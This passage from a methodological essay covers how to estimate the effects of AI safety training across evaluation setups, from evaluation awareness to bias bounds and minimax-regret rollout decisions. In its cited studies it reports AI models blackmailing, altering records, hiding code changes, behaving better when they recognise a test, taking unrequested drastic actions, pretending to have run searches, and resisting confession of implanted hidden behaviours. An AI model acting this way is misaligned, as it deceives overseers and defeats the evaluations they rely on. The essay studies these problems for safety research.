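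The system card also reports a cleaner comparison, in which safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's claude.ai website improved the model's handling of both single harmful requests and longer conversations. Both setups were chat-based.

Progress on one agentic test may not extend to others either. Anthropic earlier reported that some models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage in fictional workplace scenarios. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but describes new case studies in which agents alter records, hide a code change, mislabel a transcript or coach a human acting for them. The mitigations that worked on the first scenarios evidently did not remove every related failure.

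### Evaluation awareness

If safety training makes a model better at recognising tests, and the model behaves better when it recognises one, some or all of the measured improvement may not carry over to deployment. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 2% of runs when it recognises a test and 10% when it does not, both before and after training. Training changes only how often it recognises a test, from 20% of runs to 60%. The measured harm rate falls from 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4% to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2%. In deployment, where the model does not think it is in a test, the rate stays at 10%.

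According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but also mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model recognizing that it was being tested. Counting these mentions isn't enough to determine whether it did, because models don't always put such awareness into words, as Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports.

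Researchers can test the influence of evaluation awareness by steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B to be worse at telling tests from deployment raised the success rate of attacks on 200 HarmBench requests by 7.5 percentage points. Steering with a random pattern lowered it by 2.5 points, so disturbing the model's activity does not by itself explain the rise. This is a change in one small model's score, and the steering that raised it also modestly reduced the model's general accuracy.

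Anthropic has repeated its behavioural audits of larger models while suppressing their awareness of being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's findings for that model, which it released in February 2026. Suppression modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than in tests. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be one way the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users and suppression would remove a working safeguard.

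The original measurement understates harm in deployment if the first explanation is correct, but it may be about right if the second is. thezvi thinks it should not be difficult to find out which is correct. One way would be to check how often the same internal pattern appears when real users attempt misuse.

hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, summarises a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Suppression again increased cooperation with misuse, but the model's rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below those of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without suppression. That comparison is stacked against the newer model, as the invented example shows:

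| | Before training | After training | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 8.4% | 5.2% | −3.2 |
| Awareness fully suppressed in both versions | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Awareness fully suppressed only after training | 8.4% | 10% | +1.6 |

Mythos Preview still came out ahead, so if the steering worked well, awareness probably does not account for its whole advantage. But the steering may have been incomplete. According to thezvi, steering in the Opus 4.6 experiment reduced the model's written remarks about being tested but affected unspoken awareness less. Suppressing awareness in both versions, as in the second row, would give a fairer estimate of a training effect.

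Evaluators might instead keep only the runs in which the model shows no sign of knowing it is being tested. Anthropic's internal measurements found no such sign in about 71% of audit scenarios, and hugobowne suggests that these scenarios are a more reliable guide to Mythos Preview's behaviour. Filtering this way is reasonable for scoring one model, but risky for measuring an intervention's effect. If training makes a model recognise more tests, the runs kept after training may involve different tasks from those kept before it.

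Suppression is also hard to interpret because evaluation awareness takes different forms. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models frame a test in several ways in their written reasoning, and that these framings affect behaviour differently. It recommends reporting how often each framing occurs, because a lower overall rate of awareness could hide a change from one framing to another.

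Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results from one set of Claude Haiku 4.5 tests, which included blackmail and attempted murder scenarios. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour in these tests to represent what it would do in a real emergency, because its responses often mentioned that it was being tested and the tests were all variants of three scenarios.

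### Identification discrepancies and target differences

Each of these problems means that the setup measures its intended effect inaccurately (an identification discrepancy), that this effect differs from the one in deployment (a target difference), or both.

| Study | What varied | Effect or score | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Judge's instructions | Score | Identification discrepancy |
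| *Catching One in Five* | Nothing; it measured a judge's misses | Score | Identification discrepancy |
| Pope and colleagues | Source of prompts | Effect | Target difference |
| Fukui | Language, model and outcome measure | Effect | Both |
| Yoon and colleagues | Language | Effect | Mainly target difference |
| Tang and colleagues | Agent and visual input | Score | Both |
| *AgentBoundary* | Apparent risk and permission | Score | Target difference |
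| The three studies of tool use | Chat or tools | Score | Target difference |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Kind of test | Score; effect for the system prompt | Target difference |
| Anthropic, blackmail tests and later case studies | Scenario | Score | Target difference |
| The steering experiments | Awareness | Score | Either, depending on the intended effect |

Some of these entries depend on what the evaluator set out to measure. If an evaluator wants to know how training changes a phone agent's judgment, counting a useless tap as a safe choice is an identification error. If the evaluator only wants the rate of harmful taps, the measurement is correct, but the rate may not hold once the developer gives the agent better vision. Fukui's study raises two similar problems. The index may not measure harm, and even if it did so perfectly, harm in an invented residential facility could differ from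 harm in real use.

Judge errors are the easiest of these problems to measure, because people can read the same transcripts and label them. Labelling more transcripts from an English chat test would not let the developer estimate how much the training helps Thai users, or how much it improves the behaviour of an agent that can send messages and spend money.

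## Which results for adjustment sets carry over to evaluation setups

An analyst choosing between adjustment sets changes only the covariates and keeps the population, treatment and outcome fixed. Evaluation setups can differ in tasks, users, scoring and environment at once, and whether a statistical result applies to them depends on which of these differ. Applying the statistical methods to evaluation setups is therefore an inference, including in the three cases below, the check of each assumption and the calculations for A and B.

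### Records from a rollout

The results for adjustment sets apply directly when a developer estimates an effect from deployment records, because confounding is then the main concern. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that undesired responses about suicide and self-harm fell by an estimated 65% as the company rolled out an improved model and additional safeguards. The figure does not separate the effect of the model from that of the safeguards. An analyst with the records could adjust for each conversation's topic and language alone, or add the user's country and the date, without knowing which set removes the confounding. If at least one set does, the union of the intervals covers the effect, as it would in a medical study.

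Both versions of the model also have to be in use at the same time. If a company switches every user on one day, the date determines which model a user gets, and overlap fails for any adjustment set that includes the date. Leaving the date out can badly bias the estimate. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a design platform that replaced its underlying model while testing a new sampling method. After the replacement, server errors in the control group fell from 1.303% to 0.328%, while the sampling method raised errors by 15.6% relative to that group. If the platform had introduced the method on the day of the upgrade and compared errors before and after, the method would have appeared to reduce them by about 71%. The paper concludes that a concurrent control is indispensable.

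Even a detailed changelog may not show why a failure rate changed. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that an agent's critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points around an update in April, although its structured behaviour improved. The cause could have been a delayed effect of the update, an unrecorded change or a shift in the people interviewed, and the log was not enough to tell which. Rates also drift without a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next.

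### The same tasks, scored or staged differently

When two teams use the same tasks and differ only in how they set up or score them, both are trying to measure the same effect. The union of their intervals covers that effect if either team's overall estimate is right. Reweighting the tasks until the overall estimates agree requires the stronger assumption that one setup is right within every type of task.

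Evaluators might be able to argue only that, for each type of task, at least one setup is right. For example, A's scorer could be good at judging chat replies, while B keeps better records of what an agent did. If A were right on chat and B on agentic tasks, and the two types had equal shares, the true effect would be the average of −12 and +2, or −5. If the reverse were true, it would be −9. Both figures lie outside the range from −8 to −6, so under this weaker assumption the evaluators would have to report a range from −9 to −5.

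A change in staging can also change the task. Petri is a tool in which one language model acts as an auditor, inventing a scenario and playing the users and tools that the tested model deals with. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each step, revise them using the tested model's feedback and keep the most realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then ranked an audit as more realistic than a real conversation in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%.

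The score for concerning behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic actions nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator after a blunt order to stand down. The realistic audits were more gradual and no longer contained that kind of order. They also followed the original scenario instructions less closely, so the scores changed partly because the test was different.

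### Different tasks, users or threats

OpenAI measured the same update in three ways for conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. Undesired responses fell by 65% in recent production traffic. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses on challenging conversations, but their baseline was GPT-4o. On an automated test of difficult cases, the share of compliant responses rose from 27% with the previous GPT-5 to 92%, so undesired responses fell by 89%. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic.

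These figures do not conflict, because they describe different conversations and different comparisons. An interval from 39% to 89% would not be a range of estimates for any one effect, and an average of the three would have no clear meaning. To combine such results, an evaluator has to declare whose use the effect should describe. García Meixide and Ríos Insua give the formula for standardising a design to a declared population:

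θ* = Σₓ q(x) δ(x),

where q(x) is the share of each kind of case in that population and δ(x) is the design's effect for that kind. It works only if the effect for each kind of case is the same in the test and the declared population. With nine-tenths agentic use, this gives the earlier figures of −4.8 for A and +0.4 for B. They are 5.2 points apart instead of 2, so standardising can reveal a larger disagreement than the original totals.

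The evaluator should standardise rates before converting them into percentage reductions. Suppose training lowers harm from 20% to 8% on chat tasks, a 60% reduction, and from 40% to 36% on agentic tasks, a 10% reduction. With equal shares of each, harm falls from 30% to 22%, a 27% reduction. Averaging the two percentage reductions would instead give 35%.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that every study state the population, tasks, organisational context and AI system its findings are meant for, and what evidence would extend them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) approaches the same question through transportability theory, which covers when an effect found in one setting holds in another. It notes that interpretability researchers, who study models' inner workings, have largely not adopted the theory's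 tools.

| Method | Rollout records | Same tasks, different scoring or staging | Different tasks, users or threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union of intervals, or headline figure with its cost | Applies if one adjustment set is valid | Applies if one setup's total is right | Applies only after standardising to a declared mix |
| Reweighting until the designs agree | Applies if one set is valid and the sets share covariates | Needs one setup that is right within every task type | Same condition, and the new mix may be far from the declared one |
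| Weights based on anchor variables | Applies if there is a suitable anchor | Does not apply, because the tests look for confounding | Does not apply, for the same reason |

### A range over deployment mixes

Developers often don't know the deployment mix, or have customers whose mixes differ. *Robust Inference for Weighted Estimands* (Vilfort, 2026) shows how to report the range of effects across mixes. The analyst starts with an effect for each group, a baseline set of weights and a class of other weights that readers might prefer. For an evaluation, the groups would be types of task and the weights their shares of use.

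One such class replaces a fraction ε of the baseline mix with any other mix. Starting from half chat and half agentic tasks, ε = 0.2 allows chat shares from 40% to 60%, and ε = 0.8 allows shares from 10% to 90%. Let τ_w be the effect under the baseline weights w and τ_λ the effect under other weights λ. Vilfort proves that

|τ_λ − τ_w| ≤ H × d,

where H measures how much the effects differ between groups relative to their sampling errors, and d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two weighted estimates. If A is equally precise on both types of task, its H is 13.3. Changing the chat share by 10 points gives a d of 0.06, so A's effect can move by at most 0.8 points. With two groups, it moves by exactly that much.

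The analyst has only noisy estimates of H, so Vilfort replaces H with an upper confidence limit (15.0 for A) and widens the ordinary interval to allow for the largest possible move. With 95% confidence in both steps, the widened interval covers the effect for any given mix in the class at least 90% of the time.

| Chat share | A's effect | A's 90% interval | B's effect | B's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
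| 40% to 60% | −8.8 to −7.2 | −9.4 to −6.6 | −7.6 to −4.4 | −8.8 to −3.2 |
| 10% to 90% | −11.2 to −4.8 | −12.1 to −3.9 | −12.4 to +0.4 | −14.2 to +2.2 |

These intervals allow for uncertainty about the mix but not about which setup is right. If one setup is right within both types of task, the union of the two intervals covers the effect. For chat shares from 40% to 60%, the union runs from −9.4 to −3.2, so the training helps in every such mix. The developer can't conclude this for the wider class of mixes, because B's estimate indicates harm when chat is less than 12.5% of use.

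Real studies also differ in how much the mix matters. Vilfort reanalyses Project STAR, an experiment on class size in 79 Tennessee schools. The ordinary interval, which weights each school equally, implies medium to large gains in test scores, but even small departures from equal weights extend it to effects near zero. By contrast, the results of a study of internet access in Peruvian schools hold up under a broad class of weights.

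An evaluator with many types of task can narrow the class by admitting only mixes with suitable average features. For instance, if developers know that about a third of deployed tasks involve internet access, they can exclude mixes where the share is far from a third. Vilfort calls the narrowed class the covariate balance class. Narrowing helps only if the chosen features are related to the effect.

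### Checking the assumptions

Two scorers reading the same transcripts normally have the same target. Ahlqvist and colleagues, for instance, averaged two judge models' scores for each audit. OpenAI's clinicians and its automated test had different targets, since they compared the new model with different predecessors.

It is reasonable to assume that at least one design is valid if two teams disagree only about scoring and one of them has people check complete records of what the agent did on tasks sampled from real use. The assumption is much weaker if both teams use conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests and 5.38% of production conversations. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, every conventional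 setup could share this fault. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that passing a test must be evidence of a general safety property, not of having learned to pass it. Both setups could fail that condition if training data included examples from a benchmark that both teams adapted.

Shared covariates are features that both teams record for every task before the model acts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute built its scenarios from four such features: the goal of a research project, its method, whether the project threatened to replace the model, and whether the model worked alone. Two teams using this scheme could reweight by any of the four. They could not safely reweight by conversation length, because safety training may change it. If one team recorded only topics and the other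 only tools, they would have no shared feature to reweight by.

In a laboratory, evaluators can easily achieve overlap between treated and untreated cases by running both versions of the model on every task. But the test must also include every kind of task that occurs in deployment. Suppose a tenth of use consists of tasks that neither setup contains. The effect on that tenth could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so even if A's estimate of −8 is correct for all other tasks, the overall effect could be anywhere from −17.2 to +2.8. Tests can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

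Independent sampling units are separate draws from the population of interest, such as 1,000 separately written tasks that both models attempt once, with the environment reset each time. Repeated runs of a few tasks are not independent in this sense. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* used 500 responses to each of 55 prompts, or 27,500 responses per experimental setting. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.2, those responses would estimate behaviour on new prompts about as precisely as one response to each of 270 different prompts. They would still measure behaviour on the original 55 prompts very precisely.

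Some auditing tools create dependence between results in less visible ways. Petri's auditor can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again, so one scenario may produce several branches that share their opening turns. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate results for the last branch, any branch and the average across branches. An evaluator calculating a standard error should resample whole scenarios, together with any reworded copies, instead of individual branches.

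### When no setup is valid

If neither A nor B is valid, the union of their intervals loses its coverage guarantee. For example, if the deployment effect were −3 and the teams repeated their evaluations many times, the union would contain −3 in only about one repetition in a thousand.

The developer can instead ask how large the biases would have to be before the benefit disappeared. Let M be a limit on the size of a setup's bias, in either direction. The earlier rules for bias limits then give these ranges for the effect:

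| M (points) | Both biases within M | One unknown setup's bias within M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | −9 to −5 |
| 3 | −9 to −5 | −11 to −3 |
| 6 | −12 to −2 | −14 to 0 |
| 8 | −14 to 0 | −16 to +2 |

The bias must therefore reach 8 points to erase the benefit if the bias in both setups is within the limit, or 6 points if this holds for only one setup and we don't know which. Allowing for sampling error in the same way as before lowers these figures to 7.3 and 4.8. Biases that large are possible. In Zhang's experiment, changing the judge's instructions moved the gap between two models by 22 points, although most pairs of models would probably have shown smaller changes.

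On agentic tasks alone, where A gives −4 and B gives +2, the conclusion is much more fragile. Both biases can be within M only if M is at least 3, and we can no longer conclude that the intervention helps once M reaches 4. If only one setup's bias is within M and we don't know which, harm is possible even at M = 0, because B's estimate could be the correct one.

The limit has to cover the whole difference between test and deployment, including the task mix. If nine-tenths of deployment is agentic and B is right about each type of task, the mix alone biases B's total by −6.4 points, which exceeds the 6-point tolerance. It therefore makes sense to standardise the task mix first and set limits on the errors that remain. The standardised estimates are −4.8 and +0.4. If both setups' biases were within the limit, a bias of 4.8 points would be enough to erase the benefit. If only one setup's bias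 were within the limit and we didn't know which, no benefit would be established in the first place.

Knowing the direction of the biases may not help either. If both setups overstate the benefit, the effect is no lower than −8 based on A and −6 based on B. Training then reduces harm by at most 6 points, or about 7 after allowing for B's sampling error, and it might have no effect or even increase harm. The direction also needs checking for each model. Evaluators might assume that the benefit is overstated because they expect models to behave better in tests, but GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell when Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic.

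### Rerunning a setup with one feature changed

Unlike most observational researchers, evaluators can rerun a setup and change one part of it. If A's team rescored its full transcripts instead of only the first replies, and the effect changed from −8 to −6.5, the team would know that the change of scoring method accounted for 1.5 points. It would have to rescore the transcripts from both versions of the model.

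Such reruns can be informative. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short computer function returned in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) applied the idea to simulated mental health conversations. Replacing one concerning chatbot reply with a safer one made the next reply safer, and the difference remained detectable over the following five exchanges.

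To find out what makes a test recognisable, Souly and colleagues reran real coding tasks from their institute's own use of Claude Code in their test environment. Most models did worse than chance at telling the resulting transcripts from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. In the same environment, scenarios with an opportunity to sabotage research were easier to recognise as tests, so the task was a larger clue than the environment. If deployed models receive similar tasks, they may suspect a test in deployment too, and their suspicion during the evaluation would then not necessarily make its results wrong.

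The main difficulty is changing only one feature at a time. Karvonen and colleagues had to screen out edits that altered several at once. Steering a model's internal activity can also have odd effects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, steering towards awareness occasionally made the model respond as if its job were to administer an evaluation. Changing features one at a time can also miss faults that appear only when features are combined, and researchers can't rerun a test with a flaw removed if they haven't thought of that flaw.

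### Planting a known behaviour

Evaluators can also test a setup on a case where they know the true effect. For example, they might build one agent that takes a harmful action in 10% of runs and another that does so in 4%. A sound setup should give an estimate of −6 percentage points. If the estimate is −3, the setup is missing half the difference, and comparing A with B could not have revealed this.

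*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods. An investigator agent's success depended heavily on the training used to implant the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder. An evaluator who tested an auditing method only on the easier models would be too confident in it.

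Natural behaviours may be harder still. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading a model's internal activity. All three had helped investigators find planted behaviours, but none improved predictions of how edits to a prompt would change natural ones. One reason may be that planting a behaviour through narrow training leaves unusual traces that the tools can pick up.

A planted check could supply the test score that Bhattacharya and colleagues' weighting method needs, since the gap between the planted and reported effects should be zero for a valid setup. But a setup can pass and still give wrong results for natural behaviour, so failing the check is stronger evidence than passing it.

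### Comparing forecasts with deployment records

Developers can make the most direct check after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They graded the replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave, then applied the same graders to its real conversations after release.

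For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories where a set of deliberately difficult prompts was also available, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were not more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2.

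Williams and colleagues could also measure where the errors came from. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment again and compared these answers with its real replies, which isolated errors caused by the simulated environment. They then compared its answers to old messages with its answers to new ones, which isolated the effect of changing use. The first kind of error corresponds roughly to identification discrepancy and the second to target difference, which evaluators usually cannot separate. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

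This check will make a wrong forecast look right if graders miss the same behaviour before and after release. The study excluded business accounts, programming interfaces and conversations with attached files. Outside evaluators seldom have production data, and when Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

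A developer cannot measure an intervention's effect from records of the released model alone, but could do so by randomly giving some users the old version. García Meixide and Ríos Insua call a credible experiment of this kind an anchor, because it turns a disagreement between designs into evidence about each one. If the trial gave −5, A's bias for those users would be about −3 and B's about −1. The developer could correct future estimates for a different intervention by these amounts only if the biases stayed the same.

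Developers may be unwilling to give users a version they believe is less safe, and trials must be very large to detect effects on rare harms. A developer would need about 134,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an intervention halved calculator hacking from 35.2 per 100,000. Detecting the same halving with a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations would take about 470 million conversations with each version.

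## Which report serves which decision

A trial release can take months, and the developer often has to act on the reports from A and B before it ends. The best way to combine them depends on what the result is for. Someone deciding whether to adopt the safety training has to choose an action, while a public report has to serve readers who trust the setups differently and face different consequences.

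### A decision that turns on 7 points

Suppose the training makes the model less helpful, and the developer will accept this only if the training cuts harmful actions by more than 7 percentage points. If A is valid, the cut is 8 points, and adopting the training brings a net benefit worth 1 point. If B is valid, the cut is 6 points, and adopting it brings a net loss of 1 point. A developer who reduces the two reports to one figure gets a decision that depends on how the figure was chosen:

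| Figure | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A's estimate | −8 | Adopt |
| Precision-weighted average | −7.6 | Adopt |
| Vilfort's headline | −7.33 | Adopt |
| Midpoint | −7 | Tie |
| Vilfort's headline with ordinary squared error | −6.93 | Reject |
| B's estimate | −6 | Reject |

The precision-weighted average is the most misleading, because its 95% interval, −8.1 to −7.1, lies entirely beyond the 7-point threshold and makes adoption look safe. The headline of −7.33 suggests a net benefit of a third of a point, which neither setup supports. Vilfort notes that a reader can shift or rescale a headline, but that this shortcut fails for nonlinear uses. Subtracting the 7 points is therefore legitimate, but whether the cut exceeds 7 points is a nonlinear question. A's estimate implies that it does and B's implies that it doesn't, and averaging them does not resolve the disagreement.

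The range shows the conflict, and it is all the developer needs unless the threshold for adopting the training falls inside it. The choice is then hard. With its sampling margin, the range runs from 4.8 to 8.6 points, so all of it would favour adoption if any cut in harm above 4 points were enough, and rejection if the training had to cut harm by 9 points.

The reweighted estimate of −10 helps only a developer who is considering a release with 75% chat use. Manski also rejects the local average treatment effect, one of the precedents for changing the population. He argues that researchers who study it give up relevance to get a definite number, and he quotes the statistician John Tukey, who preferred "an approximate answer to the right question" to an exact answer to the wrong one.

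### Adopting the training for half the users

Manski prefers to make such choices by minimax regret. An action's regret is how much less benefit it brings than the best available action would, given the true effect. The developer finds each action's largest regret over all the effects that remain possible, and picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose the developer gives the trained model to a fraction z of users. If A is valid, each user left out misses a gain of 1 point, so the regret is 1 − z. If B is valid, each user included loses 1 point, so the regret is z. The larger of these two regrets is smallest at z = ½, where they are equal.

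| Users who get the trained model | Regret if A is valid | Regret if B is valid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

More generally, let g be the largest possible net gain from adoption and l the largest possible net loss. Setting g(1 − z) equal to lz gives

z = g/(g + l), with a largest regret of gl/(g + l).

With the sampling margin included, the cut is between 4.8 and 8.6 points, so g is 1.6 and l is 2.2. The developer would then give the trained model to 42% of users, and the largest possible regret would be 0.93. This calculation takes a shortcut by treating the confidence limits as firm bounds. In the full theory, the developer chooses a rule for turning data into actions and judges it by its average regret over repeated samples.

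Other criteria lead to different choices. Under maximin, which compares actions only by their worst outcomes, a developer would keep the old model for everyone. A developer who assigned probabilities to the setups would adopt the training for everyone if A were more likely than B to be valid, and for no one if B were more likely.

Minimax regret does not always single out one rule either. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that when data leave the effect only partly known, many rules can tie for the smallest worst-case regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares the regret before averaging it over samples, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. Under this criterion, the best rule always splits the population, however narrow the range of possible effects.

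All these criteria also depend on the list of possible effects. If the training really cuts harm by only 3 points, giving it to half the users has a regret of 2 points, four times the supposed maximum.

### When partial rollout is impossible or unsafe

Some decisions can't be divided. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't limit the release to half of its users. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) adds that laws, or norms of treating equals equally, may require the same treatment for everyone. For A and B, losing the option to split doubles the largest regret from 0.5 to 1 and leaves a tie. With the sampling margin included, the developer would keep the old model, because its largest regret is 1.6 points, against 2.2 for full adoption.

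Manski's calculation also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome. This assumption often fails for safeguards against misuse. If a company protects a random half of its accounts, an attacker who opens five accounts has a 97% chance of getting at least one unprotected account. Protecting half the accounts may therefore prevent far less than half the harm. An agent that sends messages or spends money can also hurt people who never chose to use it.

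If splitting users between versions is acceptable, assigning them at random also makes the rollout a trial that can show which setup's estimate was closer to the truth. The developer can then move everyone to the better version.

### Unequal costs of error

So far, a point of avoidable harm has counted the same as a point of unnecessarily lost helpfulness. Suppose the developer considers the harm three times as bad. The gain forgone if A is valid then counts as 3 and the loss if B is valid still counts as 1, so a developer using minimax regret would give the trained model to 75% of users. A developer using probabilities would adopt the training if A had more than a 25% chance of being valid. If the lost helpfulness is instead three times as bad, the share of users falls to 25%, and A would need more than a 75% chance of being valid.

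The seriousness of a possible error should not affect the estimate. Vilfort's framework has one set of weights for how bad an error would be under each design and a separate class of priors for which design is valid. A developer who worries most about missed harm can say so without pretending that one design is more believable than the other.

Conventional significance tests tolerate one kind of error more than the other, without anyone choosing that balance. Researchers usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, and Manski objects that the theory gives no reason for either figure. He also objects that the tests ignore how much harm each error would do, whereas regret multiplies the probability of an error by the size of the resulting loss.

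Suppose the developer runs a third evaluation, known to be valid, with a standard error of 1 point. The developer could adopt the training if the estimated cut exceeds 7 points, or only if the cut is significantly greater than 7 in a one-sided 5% test, which requires an estimate of at least 8.6.

| Rule | Average regret if the true cut is 8 | Average regret if the true cut is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate above 7 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
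| Estimate significantly above 7 | 0.74 | 0.004 |

Deciding by the significance test means rejecting worthwhile training 74% of the time. That would be reasonable only if adopting the training by mistake were far worse than failing to adopt it when it is worthwhile.

### Ranking many interventions

A single figure is more useful to a developer choosing among twenty interventions than to one checking whether an intervention clears a threshold. A range is enough for the threshold check if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold. Twenty interventions make 190 pairs, and many of those pairs may have no obvious order if their ranges overlap.

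Before using a single figure, the developer can discard any intervention that another beats under every setup, but needs the separate estimates to do so. Suppose one intervention cuts harm by 8 points under setup A and 6 under setup B, while another cuts it by 7 under A and 5 under B. Their ranges overlap, but the first is better whichever setup is valid.

Minimax regret is a poor tool for ordering what remains, because the order can change when someone adds an option. In this example, the developer can fund only one intervention:

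| Intervention | Cut if A is valid | Cut if B is valid | Largest regret, X and Y only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 6.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 9 | | 6 |

X is the better choice when only X and Y are available, but adding Z, which nobody would fund by this criterion, makes Y the best choice. An average with weights fixed in advance avoids this reversal. With equal weights, the averages are 7 for X, 6.75 for Y and 5.5 for Z, so X ranks above Y with or without Z. The weights should be the same for every intervention. Vilfort's headline would give B more weight for the interventions B's team had tested most, which could change the ranking for no good reason.

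A ranking can also be right despite some errors that make a threshold check wrong. If A overstates every benefit by 3 points, true cuts of 5, 4 and 2 points appear as 8, 7 and 5. The order is still right, but a 6-point threshold would pass the first two interventions, which should both fail. The ranking is no longer reliable if A's error differs between interventions, as it would if some kinds of training fooled A's scorer more than others.

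### Informing readers who disagree

A public report goes to people who will make their own decisions. *A Model of Scientific Communication* (Andrews and Shapiro, 2021) compares two ways of judging a report. Decision risk is a reader's expected loss from doing exactly what the report recommends. Communication risk is the expected loss when the reader combines the report with their own beliefs and then chooses. If all readers share the same beliefs and aims, the difference hardly matters, because the analyst can work out the best action for them. Otherwise, the two measures can rank the same reports in opposite order.

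Their first example is a small trial in which children given deworming drugs gained 0.9 kg on average and children given a placebo gained 1.0 kg, an estimated effect of −0.1 kg. Suppose everyone accepts that deworming cannot reduce weight. An analyst setting policy should treat the effect as zero, which must be closer to the truth. An analyst informing others should still publish the negative estimate, because a lower figure is stronger evidence against a large benefit, and readers can round it up to zero themselves. The trial's researchers published both groups' averages.

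In the second example, several treatments do equally well in a trial. A doctor has to pick one and might as well do so at random, but a report that did the same would hide the tie from a reader with a reason to prefer another. UpToDate, a publisher of clinical advice, tells doctors that no antidepressant is clearly more effective than the others and that they should consider other factors, such as the patient's preference.

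Andrews and Shapiro prove that making a report coarser never helps a reader who would make good use of the original. The headline for A and B omits information that can change a decision. With the same standard errors, estimates of −6.67 from A and −8.67 from B would also give a headline of −7.33 and a reconciliation cost of 2.2. A reader who trusts A and has a 7-point threshold should adopt the training in the actual case but reject it in this other one. Given only the headline, the reconciliation cost and both standard errors, that reader could not tell which case applied.

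The analyst may also want to weight the evidence differently when informing readers than when making a decision for them. Suppose everyone agrees that A is unbiased, but each reader is certain of a different bias in B, with a spread of 1 point across readers. An analyst choosing one figure for everyone would give B about 6% of the weight because its bias is in dispute, but would give it the usual 20% when informing readers, because they can each correct for the bias they believe in. A reader who thinks B understates the benefit by 1 point would change the average from −7.6 to −7.8. Readers need to know the weights to make this correction. Andrews and Shapiro note that a weighted average can still be useful when some data must remain confidential.

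One of their theorems gives more support to a single recommendation. It assumes that the audience includes every mixture of its members' beliefs. Under mild conditions, a rule that protects the worst-off reader when everyone follows it then also protects the worst-off reader when everyone decides independently. Such an audience includes people so unsure how to interpret the evidence that more detail would not help them. But the guarantee covers only the worst-off reader, and others may gain from seeing the separate estimates. The theorem also concerns rules chosen before the data arrive, so it does not directly justify Vilfort's headline, which minimises risk after the estimates are known.

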